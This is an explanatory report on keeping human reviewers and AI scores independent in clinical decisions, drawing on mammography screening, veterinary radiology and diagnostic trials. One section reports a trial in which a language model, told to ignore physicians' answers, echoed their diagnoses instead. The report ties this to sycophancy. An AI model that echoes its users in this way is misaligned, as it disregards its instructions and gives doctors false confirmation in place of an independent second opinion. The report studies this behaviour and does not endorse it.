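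Suppose a reviewer has four equally good clues and the AI has only one of those four. If the reviewer treats the AI's estimate as a fifth clue, the variance of the reviewer's answer rises from 0.25 to 0.28 times that of a single clue. If the AI also has one clue that the reviewer lacks, the variance falls to 0.22, which is better than working alone, but a reviewer who recognised the overlap would reach 0.20. In the model, withholding a weak AI's estimate is best when the overlap is moderate, and showing the reviewer the AI's estimate is never the best option when the overlap is high. Real reviewers don't fit the model exactly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists neglected the overlap but also gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

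### Two readers and a rule for combining them

For yes-or-no decisions, the value of independence depends on how the judgements are combined. Suppose two readers each catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, and either can trigger a recall. If their errors are independent, they both miss 4% of cancers (0.2 × 0.2), so together they catch 96%. They both clear 90.25% of healthy women (0.95 × 0.95), so together they wrongly flag 9.75%.

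Now suppose the second reader sees the first reader's answer and copies it in a random half of cases. In those cases, the pair performs like a single reader, catching 80% of cancers and wrongly flagging 5% of healthy women. In the other half, it performs like two independent readers. On average, the pair catches 88% of cancers and wrongly flags about 7.4% of healthy women.

Blinding the second reader therefore raises both figures. Among 10,000 women, of whom 120 have cancer, it would find about 10 more cancers at the price of about 235 more false alarms. That is roughly 24 extra recalls per 1,000 women, far above the two per 1,000 that EDITH's designers will tolerate. Other rules give different results:

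| Rule for recall | Blinded: cancers caught | Blinded: healthy women recalled | Half copied: cancers caught | Half copied: healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reader flags | 96% | 9.75% | 88% | 7.4% |
| Both readers flag | 64% | 0.25% | 72% | 2.6% |
| Arbitrator settles disputes | 88% | 2.2% | 84% | 3.6% |

If a recall requires both readers to recommend it, blinding misses more cancers but raises fewer false alarms. The last row assumes an arbitrator who recalls 75% of the disputed women who have cancer and 20% of those who do not. With this arbitrator, blinding finds more cancers and raises fewer false alarms. When two equally good readers disagree, the first is right half the time, and so is a second reader who copies the first. Blinding sends these cases to the arbitrator instead, which improves accuracy if the arbitrator is right more than half the time. It also doubles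 the arbitrator's work, from about 490 to 980 cases in 10,000.

If either reader can trigger a recall, copying a flag changes nothing, because the woman would be recalled anyway. Only copying an all-clear does harm. Under that rule, all-clears are the most important results to hide, but a worklist tag such as the German system's "normal" reveals them.

Copying also makes agreement much weaker evidence. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. A flag from one of them puts the chance of disease at 6.5%, while flags from both, if independent, raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor copies the AI half the time, the chance after two flags is only about 11%. If the doctor copies one time in ten, it is 32%. Independent judges rarely raise the same false alarm, so even occasional copying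 causes most of the false alarms they share.

### What blinding cannot remove

The 96% figure assumes that a cancer one reader misses is no harder than average for the other. Real images vary in difficulty. Suppose 80 of 100 cancers are plain and each reader finds 95% of them, while the other 20 are faint and each reader finds 20%. Each reader still catches 80 cancers, but two blinded readers together catch about 87 instead of 96. This shared difficulty reduces the number of cancers caught by slightly more than copying half the answers would.

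Norwegian screening data show how large this effect can be. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a commercial program on old mammograms. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening. Another 1,812 were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a woman has been cleared and before her next screening. When set to flag the most suspicious 3% of examinations, the program flagged 81.5% of the cancers that the radiologists had found but only 19.0% of the interval cancers. If its errors had been unrelated to theirs, it would have flagged about 67% of each group. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the program's misses and the radiologists', although neither had access to the other's results.

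Part of this correlation arises because some interval cancers were invisible or absent at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave three radiologists the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones. The radiologists found nothing that warranted further tests in 82 of the 119. An AI program gave those 82 an average score of 23 out of 100, compared with 54 for the other 37.

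Subelack and colleagues report that 13.4% of the 82 cancers scored 50 or more, the same percentage as among women without breast cancer. They see promise in the high-scoring cancers, but at this cut-off the program flagged cancers no more often than it would flag healthy women. Blinding cannot help when the image lacks the information. The proportion of such cases varies between studies. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used a layered form of X-ray, reports that reviewers judged 19 of 46 interval cancers to have shown no sign at screening.

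Training labels can also create shared errors. A model trained with radiologists' past decisions as the correct answers may learn to miss what radiologists miss. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors combined models from two different companies.

Still, people and programs do not fail on all the same cases. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that only one of the two caught. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those the humans missed. In a comparison of face-matching methods described by UNSW Sydney, combining one trained examiner's rating with the best algorithm's gave the most accurate results. But that algorithm was already as good as the best people, so its accuracy may explain some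 of the gain.

### Choosing from an algorithm's list

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, analyse what happens when a person is anchored, taking an algorithm's ranking as their starting point. The algorithm ranks n options, one of which is best, and presents its top k to the person, who must pick one. Both make random errors that follow the *Mallows model*, in which each additional pair of options in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. The person's rankings scatter around the true order if they are unanchored, and around the algorithm's order if they are fully anchored.

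Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, and each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order halves that ranking's probability. The algorithm then ranks the right diagnosis first 57.1% of the time and second 28.6% of the time, and it shows a doctor its top two. A fully anchored doctor keeps the algorithm's order two times in three and reverses it one time in three, regardless of which diagnosis is right. The doctor therefore picks the right diagnosis 57.1% × 2/3 + 28.6% × 1/3 = 47.6% of the time, which is worse than the algorithm alone. A doctor who is as accurate as the algorithm but ranks the diagnoses independently would raise this to 59.9%.

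Donahue and colleagues prove that if the list leaves out at least one option, the fully anchored person does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either of them is. Their proof pairs each case in which the person corrects the algorithm's mistake with one in which the person replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In each pair, the person is equally likely to make either change, because their choice depends only on the order of the list. But the algorithm is more likely to put the best option first, so the person replaces correct answers more often than they correct mistakes.

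The theorem's assumptions are strong. Its fully anchored person contributes no knowledge but still departs from the list at random, whereas someone who always took the first option would do exactly as well as the algorithm. The theorem also compares the person using the list with the algorithm, not with the same person working alone, so a novice might still gain from the list. In simulations with five options and equal accuracy, partly anchored people could improve on the algorithm if the anchoring was weak or the list was short.

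Independence does not guarantee an improvement either. With three options and a shortlist of two, a person who is not anchored on the algorithm's ranking still cannot improve on an algorithm that is accurate and clearly better than they are. The model lends some support to the proposal to shuffle candidate lists, since an unordered list gives the person no ranking to anchor on.

### How to measure independence

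The easiest measure is the *disagreement rate*, the share of cases on which the reviewer and the model differ. It can be calculated without knowing the true answers, but it is hard to interpret. In the two-reader example, with 12 cancers per 1,000 women, the independent readers agree on about 90% of cases, and the pair with half-copied answers agrees on 95%. The higher agreement here comes from copying, but a manager might mistake it for a sign of quality, since two very accurate independent readers could also reach 95%.

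Raw agreement is also a poor measure of performance on rare cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with 100 AI-written medical notes, five of them unsafe. Two automated judges each agree with clinicians on 95 notes. One misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five but wrongly flags five safe ones.

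In hospital records too, the same agreement rate can come from radiologists who examine an AI's alerts or from radiologists who ignore them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, and the study could not determine which. It also recorded how often radiologists hovered over the alerts. When the AI found a clot, those who hovered over 8% of alerts agreed with it 81% of the time, as did those who hovered over 45%.

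A better measure is *agreement given the true answer*, which looks separately at cases with and without the condition. Among the true cases, let m₁ and m₂ be the shares that each reader misses and b the share that both miss. The correlation between their misses is:

φ = (b − m₁m₂) / √[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

For the readers in the example, m₁ and m₂ are both 0.2. If the readers judge independently, b is 0.04 and φ is 0. With half the answers copied, b is 0.12 and φ is 0.5. The Norwegian figure of 0.56 uses the same measure of conditional dependence. A high φ does not prove copying, because cases that both readers find hard also raise it. To isolate the effect of seeing the score, researchers have to compare φ with and without blinding on similar cases. They also need the true answers, which may take years to arrive in cancer screening.

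The *revision rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer switches to the model's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance this way. Measuring the rate requires a record of the reviewer's opinion before the score appeared. The paper distinguishes the loss from following the model too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

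Suppose a reviewer and a model give different yes-or-no answers in 100 cases, and the model is right in 70. A reviewer who switches to the model's answer in exactly those 70 cases is right in all 100. A reviewer who switches in 70 cases chosen at random has the same 70% revision rate but is right in about 58, fewer than the 70 they would get right by always following the model.

*Planted wrong outputs* test influence more directly. Researchers compare the error rate of reviewers who see a wrong score with that of reviewers who see none, as Howard and colleagues did with their random labels. The difference may depend on how often the planted errors occur, because reviewers who notice many mistakes will probably trust the model less. In live work, someone also has to correct each planted error before it affects a patient or a defendant.

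### Clean labels for audits and retraining

When organisations audit a model, they often treat reviewers' decisions as the correct answers. The audit misses more errors if the reviewers saw the model's score. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and reviewers notice 60 of them when working blind but only 30 when they see the score. If reviewers make no other mistakes, an audit based on their decisions would put the model's error rate at 6% with blinding and 3% without it, when the true rate is 10%. Retraining the model on the unblinded decisions would also reinforce the 70 errors that reviewers missed.

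A random sample of blinded cases helps with both problems. It has to include cases where the reviewer and the model agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this for automated judges of medical text, with auditors who do not know the judge's verdict. If 1% of the agreed cases are wrong, a random sample of 300 of them has a 95% chance of containing at least one error, though the auditors still have to recognise it. For this purpose, the organisation can reveal the score after the reviewer records an opinion, so the patient can still benefit from the model.

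A score can change the real outcomes used as labels, as well as people's opinions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high risk scores, which makes the condition less likely. Suppose 10% of a group would develop it without aspirin and 5% do with it. A model retrained on the treated women will estimate the group's risk at 5%. Doctors might then stop prescribing the aspirin that had kept the risk low.

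Their solution is a *holdout set*, a random group of patients whose doctors never receive the score. The new model learns only from that group. Using scored patients who happened to go untreated would not be enough. Nor would recording the doctor's opinion before showing the score, because the doctor would still see the score before choosing the treatment. Some patients in the holdout set will miss out on aspirin that the score would have prompted.

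A larger holdout set gives a more accurate model but leaves more patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N. With eight times the population, the total cost is about four times as large, so the cost per person halves. If a method leaves a lasting bias in the model, its total cost grows in proportion to the population. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), Chislett, Aslett and colleagues discuss whether patients should give consent, what doctors should tell them, and whether there is enough doubt about the score's benefit to justify withholding it.

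A score can also determine whether anyone learns the outcome. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) studies models that forecast laboratory results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. If a doctor skips a test because the model predicts a normal result, nobody finds out whether the model was right. The proposed correction adds some randomness to the alerts and weights the results. For example, if a random 5% of the patients who would have skipped the test have it anyway, each of their results counts 20 times. In simulations, this method recovered the models' true performance.

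## Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion

Hide-then-reveal needs no extra staff and leaves the final decision with the same person, so it is easy to add to an existing system. Its advocates usually also expect that a reviewer who has already settled on an answer will be harder to mislead with a wrong score. The experiments only partly support this. Reviewers who answer first often follow the model less, including when it is right.

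### From first opinion to final answer

Reviewers record their first opinion on a form, and its questions limit what anyone can learn later about the score's effect. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists assessed 33 possible findings on a dog's X-ray. For each finding, they estimated its likelihood on a slider, marked it present or absent, and said whether they would want a colleague's opinion. The estimate matters because a radiologist might move from 20% to 40% after seeing the score and still answer "absent", and a yes-or-no form would not record that change.

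The form should also start with no answers filled in. In this experiment, the sliders started at 0% and the other answers at "no", and the radiologists left about three quarters of the likelihoods at 0%. Some of those zeros were probably considered judgements and others untouched defaults, but both were recorded the same way.

Next, the system saves the first opinion and reveals the score. Any later change has to go into a separate field so that it doesn't overwrite the first opinion. Building this order into the software is safer than relying on instructions. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) asked physicians to write down their own answers to a case and then paste them, with the case, into a chat with a language model. Six of the 43 physicians in that group did not always follow the instructions, and some pasted in the case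 without their answers.

Once reviewers have recorded a first opinion, the system may show them as little as a percentage. In Everett's trial, physicians saw a table listing each candidate diagnosis, its source (the physician, the model or both) and comments on the evidence for and against it. They then had to revise or confirm their answers. Requiring this choice is useful because a reviewer who moves on without responding may have considered the score and rejected it, or may not have read it.

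The reviewer who recorded the first opinion normally revises it too. For disagreements about critical findings, Fogliato and colleagues suggest safeguards such as asking the radiologist to write down a reason or bringing in a second radiologist. They proposed these for concurrent display, but they would work just as well after the score is revealed.

A useful log therefore contains both answers, the score as the reviewer saw it, the time spent before and after the reveal, and a reason for any change. The reason helps to separate revisions based on new evidence, such as a missed lump, from those in which the reviewer feels surer but may have no new evidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why trainee radiologists changed their assessments of mammograms when they looked again with AI output. When they changed the category,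 they cited an overlooked finding about as often as trusting the AI more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

### Alerts only on disagreement

Reviewers can save time if the system interrupts them only when the model's assessment differs from theirs. Fogliato and colleagues mention this as a possible design. The "safety net" alert in the German screening programme is a one-sided version already in routine use.

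Alerting reviewers only when they disagree with the model could save them a lot of work. In the veterinary experiment, the radiologists who answered before seeing the model's output disagreed with it on roughly 1,200 of 10,560 findings, so such alerts would have flagged about four findings per dog instead of 33.

An alert that always appears when the model disagrees with the reviewer still reveals the model's yes-or-no answer on every case, because the absence of an alert means that the model agrees. Only the exact score stays hidden. The absence of an alert may also falsely reassure a reviewer who has made the same mistake as the model, and no alert based on disagreement can catch those cases. The German alert reveals less, because a radiologist who clears a woman and sees no alert learns only that the software did not rate her images highly suspicious.

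### Early experiments with the public

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports one of the first large comparisons. The 1,888 participants, recruited online, each judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. Some estimated the chance that a criminal defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or miss a court date. The others estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan.

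Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 minus the square of its error. An estimate of 20%, for example, earns 0.96 if the defendant complies and 0.36 if not, while an estimate of 50% earns 0.75 either way. They randomly assigned people to six groups. One group never saw the model's prediction, one saw it from the start, and one answered first, then saw the prediction and answered again. The other three saw it from the start with additions such as an explanation or feedback.

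The people who answered first did best in both settings, though Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. These people also considered every case twice, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention. People in all conditions were unable to judge their own accuracy or the model's, or to adjust their reliance on the model to its performance.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is often cited as evidence that answering first reduces overreliance on AI, but its main result is broader. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds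 for it, or clicked a button to get it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% for the three other designs combined. Those who saw it immediately chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the other designs. People who worked without the AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the other designs recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

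Overall accuracy on this part of the task was 56% with immediate display and 57% with the other designs. These figures imply that the other designs lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points on the questions where the AI was right, which nearly cancelled out the gain where it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant differences among the three designs, so the results don't show that recording an answer first has any effect beyond that of a 30-second wait.

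Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of a 2021 experiment helps to explain this pattern. Members of the public predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, with the model's recommendation shown either from the start or only after they had made their own prediction. The original analysis found no clear difference in performance. Guo and colleagues found that answering first brought people's overall reliance on the model closer to the right level, which reduced the loss from following it too often or too rarely. But it did not make people better at telling good advice from bad, and the loss from following the model in the wrong cases rose slightly.

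### The test with veterinary radiologists

Members of the public have little relevant expertise, so the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues is a better guide to professional work. Its 19 participants were radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, with a median of nine years' experience. Eleven had concurrent display and eight had hide-then-reveal. They read the same 40 images, which the researchers had chosen partly because other radiologists had disagreed about them. Between 10 and 13 radiologists had previously labelled each image, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had marked it.

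| | Concurrent display | Hide-then-reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the model | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked present | 71% | 65% |
| The same, non-critical findings only | 76% | 65% |
| The same, critical findings only | 67% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the model was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the model useful | 36% | 17% |

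The match rates of 91% and 89% are not very informative, because the model flagged only 11% of findings and a radiologist who marked nothing would also have matched it 89% of the time. The share of flagged findings that the radiologists marked present is more informative, and it differed by six points between the two displays. Almost all of that gap came from findings that did not need immediate care. On critical findings, the radiologists seem to have judged independently with either display.

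Fogliato and colleagues also looked at findings just below and just above the model's 60% threshold for showing a red triangle. The model's confidence in these findings was nearly the same, so a jump in how often radiologists marked them suggests that the triangle itself influenced the radiologists. With concurrent display, radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. With hide-then-reveal, they marked 25% and 40%.

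The rows on accuracy show the same trade-off as the experiments with the public. They cover only the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the labels are most reliable. Concurrent display raised accuracy a little when the model was right and lowered it somewhat when the model was wrong. Since the model was right much more often, overall accuracy was about equal, at 91% with concurrent display and 90% with hide-then-reveal, compared with 94% for the model alone.

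After seeing the model's output, the radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They changed about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the model. Of the 70 changes, 47 added a finding that the model had flagged and 18 removed one that it had not flagged.

This imbalance is odd, because the published error rates suggest that, when the model and a radiologist disagreed, the model was more often right about findings it had not flagged than about those it had. After revising, these radiologists still marked about 7% of all findings as present without a flag. The model missed only about 1% of all findings, so it matched the labels in at least four in five of these disagreements. For about 4% of all findings, the model flagged something that the radiologist left unmarked. The radiologists missed only about 1% of all findings, so the model was right in at most three in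 ten of these cases. The radiologists may have been good at picking out the few flags worth accepting, but a missing flag rarely led them to reconsider a finding, perhaps because nothing on the screen drew their attention to it.

A one-sided alert like the German one would not have helped with overcalling, because the system would have to mark the findings that only the human had seen.

The radiologists with hide-then-reveal were also less likely to want a second opinion when they disagreed with the model. Both groups wanted one on about 1% of findings overall. But when a radiologist marked something that the model had not flagged, the rate was 11% with concurrent display and 6% with hide-then-reveal. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. Fogliato and colleagues think this suggests that the concurrent group took the model's output more seriously. If so, hide-then-reveal may weaken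 the human check that comes from reviewers asking someone else when they disagree with the model. However, the margins of error are wide, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

The extra step did not make the work measurably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual radiologists ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a minute. The radiologists who answered first did feel slowed down. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the model had made them faster, they gave an average rating of 2.5, compared with 4.2 in the concurrent group.

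With 19 participants, none of these comparisons is precise. Even using a lenient standard of significance, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected. The radiologists also saw a single image of each dog, with no history, and no animal's treatment depended on their answers. The experiment gives fair evidence that showing the model's output later reduces its influence on experts, but weak evidence about whether this makes their diagnoses better or worse.

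### When the model has read the doctor's answer

Everett and colleagues ran a larger trial with a language model, a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through cases with a physician. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to complete up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Two other physicians marked the answers out of 19 without knowing which physician had written them, or whether the model had.

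One group of 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google or medical reference sites, then saw the analysis and could revise. The AI-first group scored 85% on average, and the AI-second group scored 82%. The AI-second group's original answers, the baseline without AI, scored 75%. The model alone scored 87%.

The three-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 in favour of seeing the model first, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten. The group that saw the model first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would matter most to a patient, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

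The AI-first group was also faster, averaging 631 seconds per case compared with 688 for the AI-second group, though this too may be due to chance. Excluding the six physicians who had not followed the instructions raises the AI-second average to 723 seconds and makes the difference statistically significant. This comparison is less trustworthy because all six were in the AI-second group, so the physicians left in that group are not quite a random half of the sample. Answering first plausibly added about a minute to a ten-minute case.

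These physicians were far more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. After the reveal, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Perfect scores on these parts increased from 61 to 88. Some of the improvement might have come from thinking again, since no group reconsidered its answers without the model. But the trial shows that people who have committed to an answer can still learn a good deal from a model that is better than they are.

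Everett and colleagues then noticed that the model did not always follow its instructions in the AI-second group. It received the physician's answers along with the case and was told to disregard them and produce its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, they counted how often the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. This happened in 48% of the AI-second cases (about 14 of 29) and 3% of the AI-first cases (about 1 of 29). For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

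Everett and colleagues had not planned this count in advance, and the sample is small. Still, the AI-first physicians read the model's list before writing their own, which should have increased the overlap in their group. The gap is therefore hard to explain unless the model was echoing the physicians in the other group. Everett and colleagues connect this echoing to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. One suspected cause is training on human ratings, because people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

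An AI that copies the doctor's diagnoses defeats the purpose of a second opinion. In the earlier example of a rare disease, agreement was much weaker evidence if the doctor sometimes copied the AI, and the same is true if the AI copies the doctor. A doctor who sees the AI list the same three diagnoses will feel more confident, although the AI may have added no information.

The remedy is to blind the model as well. The system can run the model on the case alone, save its answer, and only then bring in the physician's answers for comparison, preferably in a separate conversation. Telling the model to ignore the physician's answers is not enough. The X-ray software at Mars didn't have this problem because its only input was the image. Blinding a language model also means checking the case notes, which may already contain the physician's working diagnosis. Newer models may echo their users less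 than GPT-4 did, but keeping the physician's answers out of the input works with any model.

The echo also complicates the comparison between the two groups. The AI-second physicians saw the model's analysis later, and their own answers had influenced it. Part of the AI-first group's advantage may therefore have come from getting better advice. A fair test of hide-then-reveal would give both groups the same model output, produced from the case alone.

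### Wrong advice after a first opinion

Experiments with planted errors should give the clearest evidence of whether answering first protects people from a wrong score. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one such experiment from 2026, led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They read them first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI plus heatmaps showing which areas had influenced it. The sessions were at least a month apart.

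Pesapane's team altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw an altered recommendation before making a decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed a correct first opinion to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

The difference is four cases. Assuming the readings are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit from answering first, no effect, or a small harm.

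The two rates also measure slightly different things. The 65 cases probably include some in which the radiologist would have chosen the same wrong category without help, whereas the 61 include only cases in which a correct opinion became a wrong one. The denominator of 180 seems to be half of the 360 altered readings (six radiologists times 60 mammograms). It would therefore include readings where the first opinion was already wrong, which could not be among the 61. If 150 of the 180 first opinions had been right, for example, the radiologists would have abandoned about 41% of those correct opinions.

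The heatmaps appeared to matter more than the order. With them, the rates fell to 17.8% when the recommendation came first and 17.2% when it came second. However, the radiologists had heatmaps only in the last session, when they were seeing the mammograms for at least the third time, so familiarity may account for some of the drop. Experience also helped, but even the most experienced radiologists changed a correct opinion to a wrong one in 28.3% of the altered cases without heatmaps, compared with 38.3% for the least experienced.

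Pesapane's team suggests that a safer workflow may need an unaided first reading, a written record of it, and teaching based on disagreements between radiologists and the AI. Their results give good reason to keep the record and use it in training, but very little evidence that the unaided reading will stop radiologists from following a wrong recommendation from the AI.

### The first opinion as an anchor

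One objection to hide-then-reveal is that reviewers anchor on their own first answer instead of the score. Fogliato and colleagues give several reasons why people might defend that answer against a better one: they look for evidence that supports what they already believe, dislike giving up finished work, and regret a bad outcome more if they reached it by changing their minds. Returning to a completed analysis also takes effort, much like resuming a task after an interruption.

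The veterinary radiologists' 5% revision rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because most of their reluctance must have had other causes. The radiologists who saw the model's output from the start had no first answer to defend, and they still left 29% of the flagged findings unmarked. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the order mattered. The eight radiologists with hide-then-reveal had about 1,160 flagged findings between them and marked 65% present in the end. Revisions accounted for 47 of those, so they must have marked about 61% on their own. Revealing the flags afterwards therefore raised the figure by about 4 percentage points, while showing them from the start raised it by about 10, if the two groups were otherwise alike.

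The radiologists who answered first may have been reluctant to change their opinions, the others may have relied too much on the flags, or both. The experiment does not show which of these explains the gap between 65% and 71%. According to the labels, only about half of the flagged findings were present, so more agreement would not necessarily have been better.

How firmly reviewers hold to a first opinion also varies a great deal between settings. Everett's physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose or fell in more than 40% of cases, and Pesapane's radiologists changed their opinion to follow about a third of the wrong recommendations. Everett's physicians had to confirm or revise their answers and received a written critique of them, while the radiologists at Mars got only a percentage and a triangle. Moving a mammogram by one category is also a smaller concession than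 adding a finding the radiologist has not seen. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these features matters.

Time pressure probably makes people stick more closely to whatever came first, whether that was the model's prediction or their own answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises three experiments with non-experts. In one, participants saw a prediction at the start and were better at moving away from wrong ones when they had more time. In another, participants answered first, and more time made them more willing to switch to the recommendation. In the third, participants under time pressure were faster when they saw the recommendation before answering than when they saw it afterwards, and about equally accurate. Hiding the recommendation until after a first answer therefore suits a radiologist reading routine images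 better than a team treating a bleeding patient.

Even in emergencies, people may form a first opinion without being asked for one. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 doctors and other trauma staff simulated cases about injured children, in which information arrived gradually and an AI recommendation came only at the end. Many participants had already made up their minds by then and used the recommendation as a check. They made more correct decisions with AI than without it, although some recommendations were wrong, and they took no longer. But nobody recorded their initial decisions, so it is impossible to tell how many the recommendation changed.

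That record is the best answer to the objection about anchoring. Even if hide-then-reveal makes the final decision no better, it preserves what the reviewer thought before seeing the score. Everett and colleagues had the earlier answers to compare, so they know that the model's advice made 12 cases worse. The same harm could have occurred in the AI-first group, but nobody could have identified it case by case. Similarly, Green and Chen could directly measure the model's influence on a person's estimate only when that person had answered first. For everyone else, their baseline had to be the average estimate of people who never saw the model.

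The record is useful only if the first opinion is a serious one. A reviewer who knows that help is coming may enter something quickly to get to the score. The physicians in Everett's trial did not seem to do this. Their first answers scored an average of 75%, and in an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians who had only conventional resources scored a median of 74%. However, the physicians in Everett's trial were paid volunteers who knew that others would mark their work. An office that wants the same effort on the thousandth case will have to check for it, and a simple way is to track how long reviewers take before the reveal. If a radiologist who usually takes two minutes over an image starts to enter first opinions after ten seconds, the log no longer contains independent readings.

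Reviewers may also be less candid if others can use their first answers against them. A patient's lawyer could use a log showing that a doctor made the right diagnosis and then abandoned it, although jurors may also give the doctor credit for reading the images twice. An organisation can reduce this worry by using the log first to find the model's weak points and only later to grade staff.

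## Two separate readings and how they are reconciled

Many European breast screening programmes have two people judge each case once, rather than one person judging it twice as in hide-then-reveal. Some of these programmes hide the first reader's decision from the second. They provide the largest body of evidence on blinding, covering more than a million women in England alone. The results apply only partly to hiding a model's score, because these programmes hide a colleague's decision.

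The term "independent" can mislead, because two papers on breast cancer screening use it in nearly opposite senses. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, write of "independent double reading" when two radiologists examine the images separately. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, use "independent" for a second reader who can see the first reader's opinion.

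### Rules for combining two readings

Duijm and colleagues describe *consensus* as an alternative to arbitration and to recalling every woman whom either reader flags. The two readers discuss a disputed case and recall the woman only if they agree. All the English centres that Cooper and colleagues studied arbitrate disagreements, and some also arbitrate cases that both readers would recall, to keep the number of recalls down.

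If both readers start out blinded to each other's opinions, a consensus discussion is a kind of hide-then-reveal in which each reader records an opinion, learns the other's, and may then revise their own.

The rule for reconciling two readings can make little difference. Duijm and colleagues studied 106,093 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2006. The second reader could see the first opinion but tried not to look before deciding. When the two disagreed, they discussed the case and referred the woman if at least one of them still thought it necessary. This led to 1,448 referrals and found 529 cancers. Referring every woman whom either reader had flagged would have led to 25 more referrals (1,473) and found one more cancer (530). Discussion changed so little partly because either reader could still insist on a referral. An arbitrator who can overrule both readers has much more power over the outcome.

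### What blinding changed in England

Cooper and colleagues studied blinding using records from CO-OPS, a trial of reading order and fatigue rather than of blinding, which covered 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. Second readers were blinded for 34.2% of the women. Fourteen centres normally used blinding, 23 did not, and six had a mixture.

When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 69.8% of the time if blinded to that decision and 74.7% if not. When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second wanted to recall her 2.3% of the time either way. Second readers thus seem to have copied some recalls but no all-clears. The copying was modest. Blinded second readers rejected about 30% of the first reader's recalls, and seeing the first reader's decision would have reversed about one in six of those rejections.

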